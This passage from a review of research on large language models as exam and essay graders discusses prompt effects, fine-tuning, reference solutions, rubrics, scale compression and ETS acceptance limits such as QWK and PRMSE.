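| Model | Default prompt | "Harsh" only | "Harsh" and lowest score | "Harsh" and no partial credit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
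| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The word "harsh" added less than two points to each model's error, so most of the increase came from the two instructions to withhold credit. Calling the model "fair" while keeping those instructions hardly reduced the error, which was still 25.05 for Mistral.

The ban on partial credit contradicts the rest of the prompt, which lists how many points each part of a task can earn. In one case, both human graders gave a student 12 out of 12, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave 0, even though its written explanation listed credit worth 10 points. The model may have followed one instruction in the score and the other in the explanation. But removing the list of points, which should have reduced the conflict, made the errors larger in all five models tested. Habibullah and colleagues do not identify the cause.

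Closed models were less affected. With the harsh version, the average error rose from 1.86 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5. None of them stopped grading, but GPT-5.5 went from about as accurate as a human grader to clearly worse. Age may explain part of the difference between open and closed models, because many of the open models date from 2024 or early 2025 and most of the closed ones are newer.

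### The same sentences on another exam

The researchers repeated the experiment on a machine learning exam from another course at the same university. Two people had graded each of the 1,038 students on a scale of about 65 points, and their grades differed by 5.13 points on average.

Here the harsh version made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better. Four models passed the threshold for a collapse, which the researchers had raised to 15.7 points in proportion to the larger gap between the human graders. Llama 3.1 8B again gave every student a 0.

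The seven improved because they had been grading too generously. With the default prompt, Qwen3-Coder 30B marked this exam 10.4 points too high on average. With the harsh prompt, it marked 1.6 points too low, and its average error halved, from 11.1 to 5.6. Across the 16 models that kept grading, the harsh prompt tended to reduce error more for models that were more generous with the default prompt (a correlation of −0.73 between leniency and the change in error).

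The harsh prompt lowered those seven models' error on the machine learning exam, but testing it on that exam alone would have been misleading. On the computer vision exam, it more than tripled Qwen3-Coder 30B's error, from 4.5 to 14.9.

### Repair by fine-tuning

Habibullah and colleagues first tried to reverse the increase in errors with more prompting, testing four models on answers from 100 students. Asking for a separate decision on each rubric item fixed the problem for only one of the four models. Grading each answer with both prompts and having the model settle the differences reduced the errors, but only to about the default prompt's level, and it required three times as many calls.

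Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of one task, worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with LoRA, a method that takes little compute and trains only a small set of added parameters. They used about 3,900 examples from the two exams, each pairing one student's answer to one question with the mean of the two human marks. They then tested the models on answers from students left out of the training data. The table gives the five models' mean error.

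| Fine-tuned on | Computer vision exam (35 points) | Machine learning exam (about 65 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Computer vision exam | 1.90 | 5.36 |
| Machine learning exam | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Both | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| *Two humans with each other* | 2.83 | 5.19 |

After training on both exams, the models did better than a human grader in nine of ten comparisons and about as well in the tenth. These comparisons used the fairer test, which treats the model as one of three graders. The harsh prompt also lost its effect after training, adding at most 0.32 points to the error.

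Training on one exam improved grading on the other, but not enough to match a human grader. To get the full benefit, a course needs human marks for the same questions. The researchers trained on answers from 80% of the students, so a course that did the same would save little marking unless it reused the questions with later students.

### Correct and false solutions

The September 2026 version of Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, varied what the model compared each answer with. Its main experiment used 1,151 questions, most worth one or two marks, from GCSEs, A-levels (the exams English pupils take at about 18) and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, so they may contain different mistakes from those in students' answers. The reference grade was the majority mark of three people.

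Five models graded each answer without a solution, with the correct one, and with a false one. To make the false solutions, the researchers had a model alter the correct answer, for example by flipping its sign or making it ten times too large. Each cell gives the average error as a share of the available marks, then the rank correlation with the human marks.

| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
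|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1%, 0.80 | 8.3%, 0.86 | 38.1%, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0%, 0.82 | 6.5%, 0.89 | 24.9%, 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2%, 0.85 | 7.0%, 0.87 | 21.6%, 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5%, 0.72 | 11.2%, 0.82 | 36.9%, 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2%, 0.82 | 10.1%, 0.83 | 38.4%, 0.62 |
| Mean of the five | 12.7%, 0.85 | 8.3%, 0.89 | 31.6%, 0.77 |

Correct solutions helped every model, DeepSeek the most. All five models were much less accurate with false solutions than with none. On five questions, every model gave 0 to an answer that the human markers had given full marks.

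GPT-5.2's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.64 when a false solution replaced the correct one, so the abstract's claim that false solutions left the ranking "intact" is too strong. The models still ranked answers far better than chance, but a mistake in the answer key would also put some students in the wrong order.

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the solution instead of checking the physics. The models did behave this way, but the prompt asked for something close to it. Whenever it included a solution, it told the model to compare the answer with that solution and be strict about what earned credit, although it also allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method. The prompts with correct and false solutions differ only in the solution, so comparing their grades shows the effect of giving the model a false one. The comparison with no solution is harder to interpret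 because the instructions changed too.

Giving the models correct solutions also had a small drawback. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given 0, often because a wrong number looked plausible. With a solution to check the numbers against, this happened only twice. But the number of answers that got 0 from all five models and full marks from the human markers rose from 9 to 12. A solution can lead a model to reject a valid answer that is worded or rounded differently.

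#### Exemplars for essays

The same study's essay experiment used 55 scripts, each with five short essays on the history and philosophy of physics, some written by students and some by AI. Five people marked every script out of 100. The models graded the scripts first with no guidance, then with the markers' content guidance, and then with that guidance plus five marked scripts as examples. The table's first two columns describe all the individual marks. In the last two columns, the model rows compare the mean of the five models with the mean of the five people.

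| Graders | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 with each other | 0.05 with each other |

The examples cut the error by three quarters, and Gemini 3 Pro's error fell from 25.1 marks to 3.4. The models learned from the examples which marks people usually give, but in every condition their ranking of the essays matched people's no better than chance.

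An error of 3.2 marks is less than half the 6.8-mark difference between two human markers, but a grader could do better by giving every script a 66 without reading it. The human markers agreed so little that averaging five of their marks cancelled most of the differences between scripts. Based on the published spread and reliability, those averages should have a standard deviation of about 3 marks, so a constant 66 would be wrong by only 2 or 3 marks.

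The lack of correlation between the models' grades and the markers' mean grade isn't good evidence that the models judged essays badly. A single marker's reliability was 0.035, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the mean of five markers has a reliability of about 0.15. Even a perfect grader would correlate with that mean at only about 0.39. With 55 scripts, a correlation of that size is hard to distinguish from the models' results, whose plausible ranges reach up to 0.39.

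This weakens the contrast between essays and structured questions that the study emphasises. People agreed unanimously on 77% of the structured answers, so a model's ability to rank answers could be detected there. The five models also graded 771 answers to harder university exam questions without being given solutions, and their marks had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 with the question setters' marks. The study can show how far examples move a model's marks on essays, but not whether they improve its judgement.

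### How much rubric a grader needs

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports the best-controlled comparison of grading with and without a question-specific rubric. Six model configurations graded the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams three times, with less information each time. They had also written most of the answers. The paper measures agreement as the intraclass correlation between the six graders.

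| What the prompt contained | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the models disagree much more, raised marks by 7.4% of the maximum and brought the marks for different answers closer together. The experiment had no human grades, so it can show when models agree with one another but can't measure their accuracy.

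Habibullah and colleagues' results are similar, and they do have human grades. On the computer vision exam, leaving out the list of points for each item changed the error of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, by only 0.12 points. Leaving out the model solution changed its grading from 1.8 points too strict to 3.3 points too lenient. But Qwen2.5-Coder 32B graded that exam much more accurately without the solution. Its error fell from 7.5 points to 3.1, perhaps because it had been penalising correct code that differed from the solution. On the machine learning exam, leaving out the solution made almost no difference to Qwen's accuracy.

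AlGhamdi describes a 2024 study by Morjaria and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 graded 60 short answers by medical students on a 5-point scale. In the two conditions without a question-specific rubric, its marks were on average 0.37 and 0.47 points higher than the human marks. With such a rubric, the difference disappeared. The rank correlations varied only from 0.60 to 0.73 across four prompts, a spread that could be due to chance with 60 answers.

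*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* tested four models on 1,200 student answers, each graded by three instructors, using a minimal prompt and a prompt with a rubric. The rubric raised every model's agreement with the instructors, and made more difference than the choice of model. Gemini 3.0 Pro with the rubric had the highest agreement, an intraclass correlation of 0.888.

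Essays have no official answer, so graders depend more on the rubric. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four small models grade 12,100 TOEFL essays with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with only an instruction to use a scale of 0 to 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B agreed better with the experts when they had a rubric, but the full version raised QWK by less than 0.01 over the summary at best. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts as the rubric became more detailed, because its marks rose further above theirs.

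A rubric can also be too general. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing the detailed rubric for one set of ASAP school essays with a generic one lowered Llama 4's QWK from 0.64 to 0.56.

*Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that more detailed rubrics improved grading on a set of operating systems questions but worsened it on another set of computer science questions. Teaching assistants had written the detailed rubric for the first set, while an algorithm had generated the one for the second, so the difference may come from the quality of the rubrics as much as from their detail.

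### Marks out of 5, 10 or 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six general collections, with tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is or how good a summary is. None was a student's exam answer. The table compares the models' mean with the human raters' mean.

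| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but the differences are small. With 150 items, the plausible range for the 0.853 is about 0.80 to 0.89, which includes all three results. The differences are somewhat more certain than that range suggests, because the same items were used each time. The best scale also changed with the task. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for chatbot answers and on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity.

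The human raters also changed scales, so the reference grade changed along with the models' grades. Much of the dip in agreement between humans and models at 0–10 may come from the six men, who were half of the raters. Their agreement with each other fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The six women's agreement with each other stayed at 0.93, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.83 to 0.81.

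Both people and models could give fractions, so they could give 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10. When a school shortens its scale, graders usually have fewer different marks to choose from, and the experiment doesn't test that change. It therefore gives an exam board little reason to switch to 0–5.

How consistently each model used the three scales is more relevant to grading. After Li and colleagues converted all scores to the same range, agreement across scales averaged 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement is chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and would have varied on a single scale too. Still, converting a model's marks from one scale to another is riskier when the task is open-ended.

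### What moves the level and what moves the ranking

Most of these changes raise or lower students' marks much more than they change the students' ranking. This is clearest in studies that report both effects for the same answers.

| Change | Grader | Average difference from human marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh prompt, computer vision exam | Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.8 → −5.4 points | 0.84 → 0.83 |
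| Harsh prompt, machine learning exam | Gemini Flash-Lite | +6.0 → −7.8 points | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Reasoning before the grade, computer vision exam | Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.8 → −0.2 points | 0.84 → 0.92 |
| Marked examples, physics essays | Five models | −12.7 → −2.3 marks | −0.04 → 0.03 |

On the machine learning exam, a few sentences shifted Flash-Lite's average mark by almost 14 points out of 65 but barely changed the students' ranking. A teacher could correct such a shift by rescaling the marks.

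Letting the model reason first improved the ranking, as did giving it correct solutions in the physics study. False solutions made the ranking worse. So did the harsh prompt when it led a model to give many students 0, because good and bad work then get the same mark, and no later adjustment can separate them. Under that prompt, GLM-4-9B's marks correlated with the human marks at only 0.19.

The prompt can change how models rank as well as how accurate they are, so an accuracy figure applies only to a model with a particular prompt. With the default prompt on the computer vision exam, GLM-4-32B was the most accurate of the 17 open models, with an error of 2.85 points against 3.14 for Qwen3-Coder 480B. With the harsh prompt, GLM-4-32B's error rose to 9.66 points, making it less accurate than Qwen3-Coder, whose error was 3.78.

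The best prompt for a given model can depend on the exam. A lenient prompt cut GPT-5.4's error on the computer vision exam from 4.69 points to 2.69, because the model had graded too strictly. On the machine learning exam, the same prompt nearly doubled its error, from 4.30 to 8.30.

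## Where on the scale the errors fall

An agreement rate shows how often a grader is wrong, but not which students get the wrong marks. Two new graders, D and E, mark the 100 answers in the invented exam from 0 to 5. Grader D is right on all 60 answers worth 2 or 3, but marks the 20 weaker answers one grade too high and the 20 stronger ones one grade too low. Grader E is right on those 40 weaker and stronger answers. Of the answers worth 2, and also of those worth 3, it marks a third correctly, a third one grade too high and a third one grade too low.

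Both graders have 60% exact agreement, 100% within-one agreement, an MAE of 0.4 and no bias, but they harm different students.

| | Grader D | Grader E |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the wrong pass or fail, if 3 is a pass | 0 | 20 |
| Students who deserve a 5 and don't get it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| QWK | 0.79 | 0.88 |

E scores higher on QWK because its marks are more spread out, even though it gives a fifth of the class the wrong result. In the research so far, LLMs tend to grade like D on long essays and like E on short answers.

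### The best and worst essays

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* breaks down the errors on the British psychology essays by the human mark.

| Human mark | Average gap, model minus human |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

School essays show the same pattern. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports how 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 American essays from 1 to 6. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. About 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human raters' scores. The researchers also ran four Claude models on 50 of the essays, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.75. But a sample of 50 would contain only about four essays with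 a 5 or 6, too few to show how that model scores the best essays.

Training on human marks doesn't necessarily remove the pattern. Gayed used a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on 480 essays to sort 12,100 TOEFL essays into three bands. The model placed 85% of the medium essays correctly, but only 73% of the high ones and 58% of the low ones.

### Why a perfect grader would look compressed

Some of this pattern would appear even if the grader made no mistakes. Suppose human marks average 62 and have a reliability of 0.6. An essay with a mark of 75 may be excellent, or it may be a good essay that met a generous marker. Good essays are more common than excellent ones, so on average some of the 13 marks above the mean are luck:

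expected true mark = 62 + 0.6 × (75 − 62) = 69.8

An error-free grader would therefore seem about 5 marks too strict on essays with a 75 and about 5 marks too generous on essays with a 50. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because of the same noise, an error-free grader's marks would have only 0.77 of the spread of the human marks. The lowest ratios in the OPRAISE study were near 0.5, which is too small for noise to be the only cause.

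Random errors in a model's marks widen their spread, which can hide compression. The slope, the average rise in the model's mark for each extra human mark, doesn't have this problem. For an error-free grader, the slope equals the reliability of the human marks.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the slopes were 0.25 to 0.30 for single models and 0.27 for the ensemble. Dividing a slope by the reliability of the human marks gives the rise in the model's mark for each extra *true* mark. The correlations between human markers mentioned earlier ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If the reliability is 0.47, the rise for the ensemble is 0.57, and if it is 0.93, the rise is 0.29. So even if the human marks were as noisy as the lowest correlation implies, the ensemble shrank real differences between essays by more than two fifths.

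The same calculation applies to the American essays, where the average human score was 2.94 and two human raters had a QWK of 0.745. If that QWK is roughly the reliability of the human scores, an error-free grader would give an average of 5.2 to essays that human raters scored 6 and 1.5 to essays they scored 1. Noise in the human scores would then explain about two fifths of the gap between the models' scores and the human scores at each end of the scale, and the rest must have another cause.

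### Graders that play safe

A grader that can't distinguish good essays from bad ones can keep its average error low by giving every essay a mark near the middle of the scale. Large errors will then be rare except on the best and worst essays.

OPRAISE's attempts to undo the compression fit this explanation. Multiplying the distance of the models' marks from the average by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university, gave them the same spread as the human marks. Compared with correcting only for Claude's strictness, this raised its QWK from 0.46 to 0.49 but also raised its average error from 6.7 marks to 7.6, because it enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences between essays. OPRAISE had also chosen each model's prompt by its root mean squared error, which favors marks near the average, so this choice may have added to the compression. Telling the models not to bunch marks in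 the middle made none of them more accurate.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical drawings scored from 0 to 5, gives more evidence that noise is not the only cause. Three LLMs avoided the lowest and highest scores, while conventional models trained for the task stayed close to the reference scores across the scale. Noise in the reference scores should have affected both kinds of model. One LLM gave a 1 to 57 drawings with a reference score of 0, but a 0 to only two with a reference score of 1. These were drawings rather than student answers, so the study shows only that LLMs can grade this way.

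On the American essays, the models' errors also varied with length. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. That model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. The models weren't necessarily wrong, because human raters may give long essays too much credit.

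Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn which model outputs should count as a 1, a 2 and so on. The table shows the results on the remaining essays.

| Method | Essays with a human 5 or 6 that got a 5 or 6 | Errors of two or more points |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, unadjusted | 9% | 7% |
| Best model, adjusted | 53% | 20% |
| Three best models plus essay length, adjusted | 71% | 3% |

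Adjusting a single model found many more of the strong essays but tripled the number of large errors. Only the combination with essay length improved both figures. Restoring the spread of marks without adding large errors therefore takes more information about each essay. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to decide grades that matter, since students could then gain marks by padding their essays.

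### Sorting by a mark the comparison doesn't use

Researchers could separate noise from real compression by having two people mark each essay independently. They would sort the essays by the first marker's marks, then compare the model's marks only with the second marker's.

In the example above, essays that got 75 from the first marker would average about 70 from the second, whose errors are independent of the first's. An error-free grader would also average 70, so it would no longer look strict when compared with the second marker. A model that averaged 65 on the same essays would still look 5 marks too strict, because it really is.

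The test depends on the two markers making independent errors. If both overrate long essays, the marks of a model that doesn't will look compressed. The OPRAISE essays have only one mark each, so the researchers couldn't run the test, and they acknowledge they can't fully separate noise from real disagreement. The GCSE and computer vision exams described earlier have two marks per answer.

### Short answers with partial credit

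Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found nearly the opposite pattern on two biology questions. Israeli high-school students explained in Hebrew why anaemia and carbon monoxide from smoking each make exercise harder. The rubric had ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer mentioned a change in energy production. The biology education expert who had developed the questions and rubric gave the reference grades.

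The test set contained answers from 152 students to each question. The researchers compared five graders with the expert:

- A second human expert.
- A BERT model fine-tuned on answers from 669 other students.
- GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, each with ten graded examples per criterion. Each LLM judged every criterion three times, and the majority decided.

The researchers also ran GPT-4o with fewer examples. The table shows the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each grader differed from the expert for answers of different quality. The "all levels" rows weight the eleven possible scores equally.

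| Criteria met | Second human | BERT | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o, 10 examples | GPT-4o, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking:** 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.96 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
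| All levels | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.66 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| **Anaemia:** 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 5.57 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 4.25 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 4.06 | 2.61 | 2.78 | 3.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 2.70 | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All levels | 0.29 | 0.88 | 3.86 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 2.01 |

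The GPT models were nearly perfect on complete answers and good on empty ones, but they misjudged two or three criteria on partially complete answers. Noise in the reference grades can't explain this, because the second human grader differed from the expert by less than half a criterion on average.

Errors peak in the middle of the scale, which means that individual criteria were harder to judge in partly correct answers. Counting criteria wouldn't produce this peak by itself either. If a model missed a fixed share of the criteria that students had met, and wrongly credited a fixed share of the others, its errors would rise or fall in a straight line from the worst answers to the best. However, the marks may have been closer to the consensus than the table suggests, because a wrongly credited criterion can cancel a wrongly refused one.

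Task-specific training helped most in the middle of the scale. The trained BERT model, though much smaller and older than the LLMs, differed from the expert by no more than 1.5 criteria at any level. Giving GPT-4o ten examples instead of two also reduced its errors in the middle, though most of the improvement came by the sixth example. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o, perhaps because the researchers had developed the prompts for GPT-4o.

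Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that experienced people may be better at judging partial answers. But the second human had also trained for this task, by grading some of the earlier answers with the expert and going over the rubric again before the test. The study doesn't show how an equally qualified biologist who was new to the rubric would have done.

Claude's results on the anaemia question don't follow this pattern. Claude must have given answers that met no criteria an average of 5.6 points out of 10, because a grader can err only by being too generous with such answers. It gave complete answers an average of 7.8. This is an extreme form of the compression seen in the essay studies, even though Claude was the best of the LLMs on the very similar smoking question. The researchers call its behaviour erratic and don't identify a cause.

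In an older study, *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, Grévisse (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 2,288 answers. When GPT-4 gave full marks, the teacher had done the same 91% of the time. But both models gave a median of a third of the marks to answers that the teacher had given zero.

#### Why essays and short answers differ

Partial credit is probably harder for models to grade because it takes more judgment than full marks or zero. A short answer gets full marks when it contains all the required points and zero when it contains none of them, and a model can check both fairly easily. To give partial credit, it has to decide whether a vague phrase is enough, or how far one mistake affects the rest of the answer. In an example from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), a student substituted a wrong value into an electromagnetism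 problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave 4 out of 5, while the human marker decided that it invalidated the later steps and gave 1. The models in that study made almost no errors on perfect solutions.

No essay is complete in this sense. A mark of 75 means a marker judged the essay better than most, and a grader that is unsure whether it is that good can safely give it a 65.

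### Pass marks and class boundaries

Compression does the most harm to students' results when a pass mark or class boundary is far from the average. Suppose human marks follow a normal curve with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10. About 21% of essays would reach 70 and get a First. A grader with the same average but half the spread would give Firsts to only 5%. Even an error-free grader would give them to 15% if the human marks had a reliability of 0.6, because some human Firsts come from luck. A university that switched to either grader would have to move the boundary to keep the number of Firsts the same.

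Errors in the middle of the scale matter more when the pass mark is also there, for example at 5 out of 10. On the biology questions, the GPT models misjudged more than two criteria per answer in that part of the scale.

The direction of the errors determines whom they harm. AlGhamdi describes a 2024 study by Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, who used GPT-4 to grade 252 thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students the system passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to. It therefore wrongly failed roughly 19 students for each one it wrongly passed. A teacher could have accepted the passes but would have had to check every fail.

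Small grading errors can also add up over a course. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, studied Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp for students in several African countries. They estimated the probability that a student had mastered a lesson from the student's answers, each graded right or wrong. An estimate of 0.9 counted as mastery.

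The estimate starts at 0.40. Three right answers in a row raise it to 0.63, 0.81 and then 0.91, which is just enough. If the system wrongly rejects the third answer, the estimate falls to 0.66.

The estimates gave the wrong mastery result for 165 of 2,388 students (6.9%) when the grading program accepted only answers identical to the expected one, and for 61 students (2.6%) when GPT-4o reasoned before grading. The paper's abstract says the 6.9% came from the grading program Rori was using at the time, but the method section shows that it came from the simpler matching program. GPT-4o's improvement over Rori's own program was therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

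The matching program's errors fell mostly on certain lessons and students. In a lesson on turning decimals into fractions, it rejected equivalent fractions, and one student's estimate was 0.13 instead of 0.91. Another student had mastered no lessons according to the program's grades, but was above 0.9 on every completed lesson according to the human grades.

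## How much agreement is enough for use

The best-known acceptance limits for automated scoring are older than LLM graders. They come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, a 2012 article by three researchers at the American testing organisation ETS. Testing bodies commonly use three limits based on it:

- The QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
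- It should be no more than 0.10 below the human–human baseline.
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. For separate groups of students, the usual limit is 0.10 or 0.15.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the rough justification for the 0.70 threshold in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so at that level the machine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary". For their own low-stakes science questions, they used an older set of labels, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". The OPRAISE ensemble's QWK of 0.61 at Cambridge is good by those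 labels but below the 0.70 threshold.

The limit on average scores is needed because a very strict grader can still pass the first limit. Grader C in the invented exam, for example, would pass it with a QWK of 0.74.

Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, so meeting all three limits doesn't qualify a grader to work alone. They also wanted evidence that the scores relate sensibly to independent measures and generalize across tasks.

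### Four graders against the three limits

The table applies the limits to results from earlier sections. The average gap is in standard deviations of the human marks.

| Grader and answers | At least 0.70 | At most 0.10 below humans | Average gap within 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GCSE English | Pass (0.75) | Pass (humans 0.65) | Not given in this form |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Cambridge psychology essays | Fail (0.48) | No baseline | Pass (−0.12) |
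| BERT scorer, ELLIPSE essays | Fail (0.54) | Pass (humans 0.50) | Not given |
| Gemini Flash-Lite with harsh prompt, computer vision exam | Pass (rank correlation 0.83) | Pass (humans 0.87) | Fail (about −0.7) |

The GCSE examiners would fail the first limit in English, and narrowly in the sciences, where their QWK was 0.69. A fixed minimum can therefore reject the human marking that the machine is supposed to match. The second limit can be too lenient. The BERT scorer was less accurate than a single human rater, but it passes because the study compared it with averaged ratings.

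A small sample can leave it unclear whether a model meets the minimum. Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.75 on 50 American school essays, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. But with so few essays, the plausible range is roughly 0.60 to 0.85, so the true value could be below the minimum.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) treats such limits as guides to judgement rather than automatic pass-or-fail rules. On two short-answer questions in one of its case studies, average machine and human scores for a racial or ethnic group differed by 0.12 and 0.145 standard deviations. The testing programme accepted the first gap because the group was small and a review found nothing unfair in the question. It rejected the second question, even though 0.145 is below 0.15, because the wording was doubtful, the group was large and many of its scores would have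 changed. It kept three other questions with QWKs of only 0.56 to 0.63, on which human raters had reached 0.53 to 0.59.

### A measure that allows for human error

ETS has since moved towards a measure that compares the machine with the true score instead of with one person's mark. It is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

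The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 0 for a grader that gives everyone the average score and 1 for a perfect grader. Nobody can observe true scores, but researchers can estimate the PRMSE if two people have marked some of the answers. They use the disagreement between the two people to work out how much of the machine's apparent error is human error, then subtract that part.

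The ETS guide suggests 0.70 as a minimum and 0.95 for a machine that directly replaces a human marker. If the marks will be rescaled, their level and spread don't matter, and the guide allows a simpler figure, which is the squared correlation between machine and human marks divided by the reliability of one human's marks.

If QWK is treated as a correlation, this figure for the best model on the GCSE answers is about 0.87 in English, 0.88 in maths and 0.79 in the sciences. All three are above the minimum but below 0.95. The equivalent figure for a single examiner is the examiners' agreement with each other, which was 0.65 in English, 0.84 in maths and 0.69 in the sciences, so by this standard no examiner could replace another.

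ETS asks more of machines than of human markers because it expects one marker's errors to be mostly unrelated to anything else about the student, whereas a machine's errors may be related to the student's background or writing style. A machine also repeats the same error on every script. This is a good reason to test the machine for such patterns, but a weaker reason to require a fixed 0.95, since a grader with small, harmless errors could also fall below it.

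For the Cambridge essays, the result again depends on the missing figure for how closely two human markers agree. OPRAISE's May report gives the ensemble a rank correlation of 0.65 with the human marks. If two markers' grades correlated at 0.93, the ensemble would score 0.45, which is below the minimum. If they correlated at 0.47, it would score 0.90, which is well above the minimum but below 0.95.

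Casabianca and colleagues tested how much a poor PRMSE affects students' results. They added noise to the machine's scores on one writing question from an English test with 11,532 test takers, then checked how many people still got the same overall performance level as with human scoring.

| PRMSE on the one question | Same level, 32-question test | Same level, 16-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (no noise added) | 99.3% | 98.8% |
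| 0.79 | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.46 | 96.8% | 90.0% |

The question was worth less than 5% of the marks in the longer test and about 9% in the shorter one. A university essay can be worth all the marks, so an error rate that does little harm on one question among 32 could do a great deal of harm on an essay.

PRMSE can also mislead. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a QWK of 0.86 and almost no average gap. If human errors are independent, those figures can't all come from the same answers, possibly because PRMSE depends on the answers with two human marks, which are often a small subsample.

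### What an error costs in each use

The ETS guide sets higher thresholds when the stakes of the test are higher and when the machine's score counts for more of the final score. It also sets higher thresholds for opaque models, including every LLM grader, because nobody can inspect which features of an answer produced the score. The table shows what the guide's reasoning implies for four uses, though the guide doesn't give a figure for each.

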